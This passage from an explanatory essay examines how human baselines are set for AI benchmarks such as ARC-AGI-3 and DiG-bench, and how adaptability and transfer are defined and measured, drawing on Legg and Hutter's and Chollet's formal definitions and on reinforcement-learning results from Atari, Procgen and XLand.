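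Each person could try a game only once, for at most 30 minutes, but could restart the current level. ARC Prize requires first attempts because it wants to measure how quickly someone learns an unfamiliar game. It had already collected many plays from its website, but *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that these could not serve as a baseline because some people might have played anonymously before logging in.

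The payment scheme again gave people a reason to skip hard games, and a few participants rushed through many games with little effort. ARC Prize excluded their sessions. It also counted a play as an attempt only if the participant took more than 30 actions, so success rates from this study are not directly comparable with those for ARC-AGI-2.

A game qualified for the benchmark if at least two of about ten people completed all its levels. ARC Prize's claim that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans" therefore describes the panel's combined results. Each session covered only about nine of the 135 games. A game could also qualify by chance. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of ten randomly chosen testers finished it.

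ARC Prize has published results for the 25 public games, which people fully solved in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All 10 people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. On 15 of the 25 games, most players failed. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but the rate is still only 45% without it. The private games, which determine official AI scores, are harder for both people and machines, so people's rate on them is probably lower.

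But a full solution is a strict standard. At least ten of the 14 people who played bp35 completed six or more of its nine levels, so they had learned a good deal about the game.

### Why the ARC-AGI-3 baseline changed

ARC Prize scores an AI system by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline. The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count. It is now the median count among players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of players completed it.

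Suppose four out of ten people complete a level, in 20, 25, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline is 25 actions and the new one is 40, so an AI system that takes 35 actions falls short of the old baseline but beats the new one. Both baselines ignore the other six people, so neither reflects the median participant, who did not complete the level.

The change was meant to reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, an early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions, and players couldn't know this in advance. With the second-best run as the baseline, a couple of lucky players could set a standard that others could not meet by good reasoning alone.

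ARC Prize also began to give some credit for beating the baseline on a level, so that one poor level would hurt a strong overall result less. Together the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. One reason may be that the old and new baselines are often the same. When only two or three people complete a level, the second-best player is also the median under ARC Prize's rule. According to the published results, only two or three people completed the last level in five of the 25 public games.

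momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the method gives people 100% by definition, without any analysis of how the average person would score. This is a fair criticism of the headline claim. Levels that a player doesn't complete count as zero, so a typical participant would score well below 100%.

Action counts still allow a comparison with the people who succeeded. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model, in a harness suited to OpenAI's systems, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It therefore needed less trial and error than the typical successful player. Since most people failed to finish many of the games, its lead over the typical participant must be even larger.

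### Which people to test

The San Francisco participants had varied jobs, incomes and levels of education, but all of them could come to one testing centre and were willing to play puzzle games for money. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's proposal to test a demographically representative sample of adults. Researchers would then place each AI system within the range of human scores on each of ten mental abilities. They could say, for example, that a system reasons better than 80% of adults but learns more slowly than most. This would be more informative than a single pass mark, and researchers would not have to choose one person or panel to represent everyone.

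The choice of participants may affect human scores less on abstract puzzles than on other tests. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance on ARC-AGI-2 and occupation, technical experience or any other background factor they recorded. But participants reported their own backgrounds, and the study could not show how people unlike its volunteers would have done.

For specialised work, a representative sample of adults would be too low a standard. Most adults could not do METR's programming tasks, so a model that beat them might still be useless to a software company. The relevant comparison is with people who do the work for a living, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on their qualifications.

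*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who report a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. Those without a human baseline should explain why.

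Declerck and colleagues would add pay, training and the rule for combining answers. They also ask researchers to publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score differently. The game-by-game results for ARC-AGI-3 show why this is useful, because anyone can use them to compare the 42% of plays that succeeded with the 100% in the headline.

### Can people and machines take the same test?

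People and AI systems take a test under different conditions even when they get the same instructions. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired or bored, but people can't, so researchers usually give each person a small part of a long test and combine the results. This is one reason many human baselines describe a group, and there may be no one who has taken the whole test.

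People and AI systems may also have different tools during a test. The human participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study had neither a scratch pad nor a way to run code. In one set of trials, GPT-6 Astra had both, and it wrote small programs to track each game and plan its moves. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Removing the tools makes the test conditions more similar, but also less like ordinary work, where people and AI systems can both use a computer.

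Even the cost of a human attempt depends on what is counted. ARC Prize estimates that it paid participants about $12.78 per game before bonuses, mostly for their time and willingness to come. At electricity prices, the energy a participant's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Prior experience is the hardest thing to equalise. An adult trying a puzzle game has decades of experience with objects and often with other games, while a language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The ARC-AGI tests are designed to require only basic notions such as objects, shapes and simple physics, which reduces the advantage of specialised knowledge but cannot make prior experience equal. The imbalance was more direct on SuperGLUE, where the human annotators in most of the tests practised on 20 or 30 examples, while developers trained the leading systems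 specifically for the tasks.

Which conditions should be equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the aim is to find out whether people or models learn faster, it makes sense to give both the same information and let neither practise, as ARC Prize does. If the aim is to find out which would do a job better, each should have its usual tools and training. Researchers can also test people under several conditions, as Kang and colleagues did, and check whether the conclusion changes. Six of their 20 models had higher overall accuracy than people in all four conditions, so the choice of condition did not affect the conclusion for those models.

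## How can adaptability be defined and measured?

Researchers have to define fast learning before they can test whether people or AI systems learn faster. Two mathematical definitions of intelligence give them very different starting points. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) measures how well a system performs across every environment a computer could simulate. Chollet measures how little knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at new tasks. A huge lookup table could score very highly on Legg and Hutter's measure but would score close to zero on Chollet's.

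### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter describe intelligence in terms of an agent, which is anything that chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. It sees the result and receives a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can notice this and change its guess.

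Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this description, so the agent's intelligence can be a weighted sum of its results in all of them:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence. μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never give more than 1 in total reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of random digits has high complexity because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out.

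The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of program length, so simple environments dominate the sum. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 30-bit program about one billionth. Long programs far outnumber short ones, but the coding scheme keeps the total of all the weights at or below 1, so environments whose programs exceed a certain length together add very little.

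Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Under these weights, driving through a city or running a household would count for almost nothing, because either would take a very long program to describe. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs.

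The measure penalises narrow skill. Deep Blue would collect nearly all the available reward at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could not exploit even the most obvious pattern elsewhere. Legg and Hutter show that a very basic agent, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, would score higher. Fast learning also raises the score, because an agent that is slow to work out its environment misses rewards. But the formula does not lower an agent's score for using more computing power or for relying on knowledge that its builders put in.

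Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because it has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent in a large random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011) take up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warn that building a practical test is "not straightforward".

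Hernández-Orallo's related C-Test avoids the difficulty by using a measure of complexity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. One question, with a complexity of 9, asks for the next letter after a, d, g, j. The answer is m. Researchers have given the test to people and obtained plausible results. Legg and Hutter object that it tests only prediction, whereas an agent in the world also has to act.

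### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's definition starts from the problem that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore divides by both. For a single task, the idea is:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over many tasks and over the different ways in which training might go:

intelligence = average over tasks T in the scope of [ω × θ × sum over C of (P(C) × GD / (P + E))]

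The scope is the set of tasks on which systems are compared. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of reaching that level, which also puts different tasks on a common scale. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and P(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that lead to the required skill, so a system that succeeds with half of its possible curricula gets roughly half the score.

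The other three terms are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors (P) are the share of that solution already present in the system before training. Experience (E) is the relevant new information available to the system in the training data at each step, summed over all steps. Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that the system still lacks when given both its starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training data. Chollet describes this as the share "explained" by those two things, but his formula gives the unexplained share, which is consistent with his statement that the difficulty is zero when the training solution already works.

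One of his examples shows why a rule that fits the training data may still fail on new data. A system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits both points is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails if the test point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

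In an example with invented numbers, three systems reach the same skill of 0.9 on one task, with a value of 1 and only one possible course of training.

| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from 10 examples | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Learns from a million examples | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.00045 |
| Already contains the solution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

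The fast learner gets 4% of the solution from each of its ten examples, for a total of 0.4. The slow learner absorbs so little at a time that each of its million examples still contains, on average, 0.1% of the solution as new information, for a total of 1,000. The fast learner therefore scores 2,000 times as high. The real gap would probably be wider, because a million examples cover more of the possible situations and leave less to generalise. The third system resembles Deep Blue in that its skill comes from what its builders learned.

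This formula measures experience as an amount of information, so examples that only repeat what a system has already learned don't count against it. A fast learner gets the same score whether its training stops early or continues with such examples.

### Grades of generalisation

Generalisation difficulty formalises a scale that Chollet also describes in words. Programs at the bottom of the scale don't generalise at all. One example is a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation, so nothing in the game can be new to it. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the builders did not foresee. Household robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere would need it.

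Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. In 2019, before today's language models, Chollet said that only people, and possibly some other animals, had this ability, and that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

A task can be new to a system but familiar to its builders. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer knew what such puzzles looked like, solved the general problem himself and wrote the solution as code. Chollet compares such a program to the paper on which someone has written a proof.

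He therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which requires only that the situation is new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which requires that it is new to the developers as well. In CoinRun, for example, a video game for testing learning programs, each program plays levels it has never seen, but its developers have the software that generates the levels and can produce as many as they like for practice. A language model's training data may also contain a task that its developers have never heard of, so a tester has to check that the task is new to both the model and its developers.

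### Designing a test of adaptability

Test designers can control the quantities in Chollet's formula even though they cannot calculate them. To require real generalisation, they can write new tasks and hide them from developers until the test. The drawback is that designers have to replace tasks that have become familiar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that scores on the first and second versions of ARC-AGI are not directly comparable.

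Designers should also list the priors that a test assumes. Chollet recommends limiting these to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire soon after. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that some of them pursue goals, that small quantities can be compared and added, and that things have positions and shapes. A fair test would avoid words, arrows and chess pieces, which people have to learn about. Chollet thinks a system with much more built-in knowledge should not take the test. A system with less would be at a disadvantage.

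Limiting experience means giving every system the same modest amount of training data, about as much as a person could work through. The tasks must also be ones for which developers cannot generate unlimited practice material.

The score should then reflect efficiency. Chollet proposes choosing a level of skill that all the systems can reach and comparing how much experience each needs to get there. Comparing the highest skill each can reach would not measure intelligence as he defines it. A test could also count computing power, time, energy or the risks a system takes while learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) says that the ARC tests use hidden tasks and treat computing cost as part of the result.

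### Transfer curves and adaptation budgets

Which system learns better can depend on how long the test runs. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 points and then earns 1 point per round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has 90 points and the explorer has 36. Their totals are equal at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

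Transfer is best shown as a curve of performance on new tasks against the adaptation budget. The budget is the data and human help that a system is allowed to use to adapt to those tasks. The curve's height at zero budget shows how well prepared the system was, and its rise shows how much the system gained from adapting.

Human effort is part of the budget but is easy to overlook. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) notes that people adapt language models to new tasks by writing prompts, choosing documents for the model to consult, or fine-tuning it (training it further on the task). In each case, "The human has been moved, not removed." If two systems each get ten examples but an engineer also spends a week improving the prompt for one of them, that system has had a larger budget.

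Kriuk would measure a system's adaptability by how few settings people have to choose for it, ideally none, provided that it still performs well on varied tasks. A typical machine-learning project involves at least fifty such choices. This measure covers one kind of human help, but a system with no settings could still need a million examples, so the amount of data has to be reported too.

Testers also need to say how far the new tasks are from the old ones. Chollet's formalism defines this distance as the share of the new task's solution that the old task's solution does not supply. Most of a chess program would still be useful if the pieces started in different positions, so this is near transfer. Almost none of it would help with driving a car, so any benefit there would be far transfer. The difference between near and far transfer is a matter of degree. Nobody can compute the distance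 exactly, so testers have to judge it and describe both sets of tasks.

The following invented results show the percentage of new tasks that two systems solve after adapting with different numbers of examples.

| System and type of transfer | No examples | 10 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, near | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| A, far | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| B, near | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| B, far | 20% | 50% | 70% |

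System A is better at near transfer with every budget, and B is better at far transfer. A combined score would hide this and depend on the mix of tasks. With ten examples, B leads 57.5% to 47.5% if half the tasks are near and half are far. If 80% of them are near, A leads 70% to 62%. Developers could therefore make A look more adaptable than B just by adding tasks similar to those A had practised.

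### Can anyone calculate the terms?

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it. *On a measure of intelligence* adds that no program can even approximate these lengths to within a fixed error. It also shows that generalisation difficulty depends on the programming language in which the solutions are written. Suppose a solution is 100 bits long in one language and 1 bit of it is missing after training, so the difficulty is 1/100. In a language that needs a million extra bits for every program, the same task's difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1.

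One remedy is to use a single language throughout, with as little built-in information as possible. The example also depends on an extreme difference between languages, and Legg and Hutter argue that reasonable languages differ only slightly. But they accept that changing the language can change how their own measure ranks agents. Even a modest difference could distort Chollet's ratios for puzzles with short solutions.

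Legg and Hutter's broader reply is that a definition can be useful without being a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence of numbers as one without any pattern, even though nobody can check for every possible pattern. Statisticians test for as many as they can. If randomness meant only passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

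*On a measure of intelligence* concludes that the mathematics is not essential to Chollet's approach and works better as inspiration. This seems right. The formula gives good reasons to control for priors and experience, but scores on real tests are not calculated from it. Showing that a test measures adaptability therefore takes other evidence, and Chollet suggests checking whether success on the test predicts success at a range of real tasks.

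### Is pretraining a prior or experience?

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn from an enormous collection of text. Whether pretraining counts as priors or experience matters in Chollet's formula, which adds the two together but measures them differently. Priors are the useful information the system has at the start, and they cannot exceed 1, which represents the whole solution. Experience includes all the useful information the system had the chance to learn, even if it took a thousand attempts to absorb it.

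When the slow learner from the earlier example moves on to a related task, a tester could count its million old examples as a very large amount of experience. The tester could instead treat the trained system as the starting point, so that the examples count as priors, with a value of at most 1 however wasteful the training was. The second choice makes the slow learner look far more efficient, although it may also lower the generalisation difficulty, because the system already knows part of the new solution.

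Human evolution raises the same problem. Chollet counts innate knowledge as a prior and argues that people have little of it, because evolution can only encode slow-changing facts about the world in genes. He does not count inherited ways of learning as priors, since they are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. He admits that the line between the two is blurred.

Midler and Vazquez (2026) also treat evolution as setting the starting point for a brain's learning. Buckman goes further in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, comparing the training of neural networks to evolution. Unlike people, these networks have separate phases for training and use. If Buckman is right, human learning should be compared with what a trained model can learn while in use.

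Driving is a common example in this dispute. *The sample efficiency black hole* says that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, a LessWrong post, responds to simpler versions of this comparison by arguing that learner drivers are "fine-tuned" after about two decades of pretraining. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours, more than 4,000 times the 20 hours of driving practice.

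On the essay's figures, people are far more efficient from either starting point, but the size of their lead depends heavily on which one is used. Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by reporting the data used before the new task separately from the data used to learn it. Chollet advises comparing only systems with similar priors, but this is hard to do when comparing people with language models.

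### Does it matter how a system learned?

Legg and Hutter don't mind if an agent relies on an absurdly large table of ready-made answers, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They also reject efficiency as part of the definition. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) similarly holds that a language model that can no longer learn but always answers correctly in some field is intelligent in that field. It treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension of intelligence.

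Part of this disagreement is about how to define the word "intelligence". Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in asking whether a definition is satisfactory, since there may be no fact about whether it is correct. On this view, a good definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, simple and fruitful for research. Chen prefers a definition based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. Chollet likewise says he is not offering the one true definition.

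*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is practical to treat intelligence as the ability to learn, because this has an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. If testers instead treated intelligence as the ability to do things, they would need an ever-growing list of things to test. To measure adaptation speed, they would still have to decide which tasks to use and what level of skill the system must reach.

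Goldfeder and colleagues criticise both formal definitions. They argue against Legg and Hutter that no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. They also argue that Chollet contradicts himself by calling human abilities "general" when they are "only 'general' in a limited sense". The criticism of Chollet is about his choice of word and would not change any result of his measure. The criticism of Legg and Hutter weakens the case for using their measure as an engineering goal more than the case for using it to rank systems, because one system can outscore another without doing well in every environment.

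How a system learned also matters as evidence of how it will handle situations that nobody has tested. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when people only want a system to do a known task. A lookup table with good answers for every environment would handle untested situations too, but a tester can only try a limited number, and a table that covers only the test questions would get the same score. A system that learned the tasks from a few examples gives the tester better grounds to expect that it could learn others.

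## How is transfer to new tasks tested?

Much of the research on transfer uses video games, because every attempt produces a score and a program can play far more often than a person. The programs, called agents, learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and come to favour the ones that earn points. To measure transfer, researchers train an agent on some games or levels and score it on others. For years, though, most researchers using the best-known set of games tested each agent on the game it had trained on.

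### Human-level scores on Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment dates from 2013 and lets agents play games made for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Researchers usually report results on 57 of them. Raw scores are not comparable between games, so researchers convert them with this formula:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

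An agent that presses buttons at random gets 0%, and one that matches the human baseline gets 100%. In Skiing, where scores are negative because they count lost time, random play averages −17,098 and the human baseline is −4,337. The best possible score is −3,272, or 108%. Other games allow much higher percentages. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that an agent called MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider.

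An average score can hide failures in individual games. MuZero's mean across the 57 games was 5,662%, the highest in the comparison, but it missed the human baseline in six games and played Venture no better than chance. DeepMind's Agent57 had a lower mean of 4,766% but was the first agent to beat the baseline in every game. For each game, it adjusts how much it explores and how much weight it gives to distant rewards. Exploration matters most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. The human baseline is not the limit of human skill, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate what people can do.

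The result is broad because the researchers used one training method with one set of settings across the games. However, they trained a separate agent from scratch on each game. Skill at Skiing could not help with Pong, so the result provides almost no evidence about transfer.

Each agent also needed a lot of play. Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, and on Skiing after 78 billion. Atari agents usually act once every four frames, and *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) equates 100,000 of these actions with about two hours of play. At that rate, 5 billion frames are nearly three years of non-stop play, and 78 billion are more than 40 years.

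Later agents learned faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored 3,094 points in the game Alien after a billion frames, while a newer agent, MEME, scored about 41,000 after 200 million. Those 200 million frames still amount to about 1,000 hours of practice at one game.

### Small changes to a familiar game

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed the game so that the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, but trained agents did worse because they had learned to watch the opponent.

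The researchers made such changes by overwriting the console's memory while a game was running. They then compared agents and people on 15 games with one change each. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the change stops all the cars. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the changed version for 15 minutes each.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell clearly in only one, Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. IMPALA, which held up best of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels handled new colours well, but most changes to the gameplay still sharply lowered their scores.

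Blüml and colleagues chose changes they expected to cause problems for agents but not people, so these figures show that such failures exist but not how common they are. The human participants could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents could not, so part of the human advantage may come from learning quickly. An agent's score can also remain high after a large drop. Across a wider set of changed games, IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average.

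### Unseen levels in Procgen

An Atari agent meets nearly the same situations repeatedly, so it can do well by more or less memorising what to press. Procgen, a set of 16 games from OpenAI, makes memorising harder because a program generates the levels, with new layouts, backgrounds and objects each time. Researchers train an agent on a fixed number of levels, usually 500, or 200 in an easier version, then test it on levels drawn from the full range. Chollet objected that CoinRun, now one of the 16 games, allowed unlimited practice, and the limit on training levels addresses that objection.

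Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did equally well on seen and unseen ones. The researchers also presented levels in a fixed order, as Atari games do. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

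The table shows how PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored on four of the games after training on 200 levels of each. The scores on seen and unseen levels come from *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Cobbe and colleagues provide the other two columns, one of which gives the scores of an agent trained without seeing the screen.

| Game | Seen levels | Unseen levels | Agent that cannot see | Maximum |
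|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 10.0 | 9.0 | 5 | 10 |
| BigFish | 18.1 | 4.3 | 1 | 40 |
| Maze | 9.9 | 5.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Heist | 8.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10 |

In the game Maze, the agent controls a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. It almost always succeeds in the mazes it trained on and succeeds in about half of the new ones. An agent that cannot see the maze does just as well in new mazes, probably because some are tiny, so the trained agent seems to have learned nothing that helps it find its way through a new maze. In CoinRun, by contrast, most of the agent's skill carries over to new levels.

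In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) makes the same point by comparing trained agents with random play. In Heist, where the player opens locks to reach a gem, Keshari's agents averaged 2.88 on unseen levels, while random button presses averaged 3.15, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Longer training raised the score on seen levels to 6.94, about twice the random score, but not on unseen ones. These were small training runs, so larger ones might do better.

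Even a good result on unseen levels shows only near transfer, because the game stays the same. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a broader test, a 2020 competition whose organisers built four extra games to evaluate the entries. Entrants could not tailor their methods to the games that decided the result.

### Learning within a few trials in XLand

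Procgen measures how well an agent does on a new level straight away. DeepMind's XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, also measures how fast an agent improves at a new task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team gave each task its own rules about objects. If a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent knows its goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden, and it has to discover those by experimenting. Combining the wrong pair of objects can make the goal unreachable for the rest of the attempt.

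The agent, AdA, trained on tasks from a space of more than 10^40 possibilities, with up to six attempts, or trials, at each. A trial lasted between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then returned to its starting state, but the agent kept its memory of earlier trials. An automatic curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. During the final test its weights stayed fixed, so any improvement between trials had to come from memory. The scores from successive trials form a transfer curve.

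AdA typically used its early trials to discover the hidden rules, then found a solution and made it more efficient. It solved difficult new hand-designed tasks within minutes. In a human study, it adapted about as quickly as people who had trained in XLand. Versions of AdA that could look back at individual past moments adapted successfully, but versions with a plain recurrent network, an older design that compresses the past into a running summary, did not.

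This is much stronger evidence of adaptability than Agent57's scores, because AdA learned new tasks with about as much experience as people did. But the test tasks used the same kinds of objects, movement and rules as the training tasks. AdA had in effect practised learning XLand tasks, so the result does not show whether it could learn anything outside XLand as fast.

### Hidden rules for language models

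Language models learn so much in training that a test of adaptability needs rules they cannot have read about. For *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 such text games and kept 49 private. The player sees a short string of characters and a few possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. In one game, a hidden rule is that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Language models can read text more easily than the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-3, so poor visual perception is less likely to explain a failure.

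In one public game, players learn that they can build a bridge by activating an object they carry. They then reach a barrier too wide for the bridge. Many of the games have a "creative mode" for free experiments, where a player can discover that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. The benchmark counts only wins, so it doesn't penalise players for such experiments if they stay within the step limit.

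Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model tested on the full set between May and August 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules, without advice on strategy, it won 69. It could evidently plan and carry out the moves, so its main difficulty was discovering the rules.

For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt. As with the ARC tests, this describes the group rather than a typical player, and many of the players came from puzzle-solving communities. Battleday and colleagues used the players only to confirm that people could win the games, so we can't tell from this whether Opus 5 is better or worse than an average person. People and Gemini needed about the same number of steps on levels they both completed (49 and 46 on average), but this comparison leaves out every level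 where Gemini failed.

Newer results are higher. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. In a basic harness, it won 11, 16 or 19 games, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. They also built a harness, called Schema, in which the model writes its understanding of the game as a computer program. Schema checks the program against every move so far, lets the model use it to plan, and interrupts a plan as soon as the game does something the program did not predict. With Schema, GPT-6 Astra won 19, 20 and 21 games at the same three reasoning settings.

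DiG-bench also has 49 private games, so a perfect score on the public games does not mean that the benchmark is solved. The public games do not appear to be easier than the private ones, since Gemini won a similar share of each. But developers can study the public games, which may help a harness do well on them.

Another approach separates learning about a world from using that knowledge. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, let players explore 43 small grid worlds without any goal or reward. Players then had to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when a world's rules had changed, or plan how to reach a target arrangement. They knew the type of question in advance but not the question itself, so they had to learn how the world worked in general.

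On these tasks, 517 people substantially outperformed five leading AI models. Warrier and colleagues think the models were worse at exploring and at revising their beliefs. The study, from October 2025, predates all the models that did well on DiG-bench, so it is weak evidence about the current gap between people and models.

### Does learning last?

Every game of DiG-bench starts with a blank record, so nothing a model discovers in one game can help it in the next. Whether earlier learning helps with later tasks depends partly on where the learning is stored. Training, which is how Agent57 learned, changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the change stays for all later tasks. A model can also learn from its context, the material it can take into account at one time, as language models do during a game, but that learning is lost when the context is cleared.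 An agent can keep it without changing the weights by saving notes in a file and opening the file during another task. People can read and correct the file, and a different model can use it.

MazeBench tests whether an agent can build up knowledge over a very long game. Its world has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems, with lifts, bridges and other mechanisms that players have to work out. Over 36 hours, GPT-6 Astra in the Schema harness collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms. The median for the 50 best human players on the public leaderboard was 29 gems and about 137 rooms. These players spent a similar amount of time on average but used more than twice as many actions.

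Zeng and colleagues describe one clear case of lasting learning. Early in the run, the agent worked out that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a new ice maze in another room. By then the harness had condensed the model's context at least 20 times, but the agent's program still contained the rule. The agent used it to plan a 38-action route to a gem, and every step went as predicted. To know how much the rule helped, researchers would need to put an identical agent into the later maze without the earlier experience.

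Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in ordinary scientific work with *NIBench*, a benchmark of 56 tasks in brain scan analysis. They split the tasks into two halves with similar mixtures of difficulty, scan types and software. Agents worked on the 28 tasks in one half without step-by-step instructions, and a model then turned the records of successful and failed attempts into files of advice, called skills. This process ran for up to three rounds and did not change any model's weights. The researchers tested the agents on both halves before and after the process, and chose each model's best round using only its results on the practised half.

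All five models improved on the tasks they had practised, by between 0.071 and 0.250 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the held-out tasks, the average gain was only about 0.05. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.726 to 0.976 on the practised half but fell from 0.821 to 0.798 on the held-out half. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most on the held-out half, 0.131, equivalent to solving nearly four more tasks. Its gain did not grow with more practice and was down to 0.095 after the third round.

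The skill files one model produced could also help other models. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model, scored 0.363 on the held-out tasks with its own files and 0.452 with files from either Claude or GPT. Files from another model beat a model's own in four of the six combinations tested.

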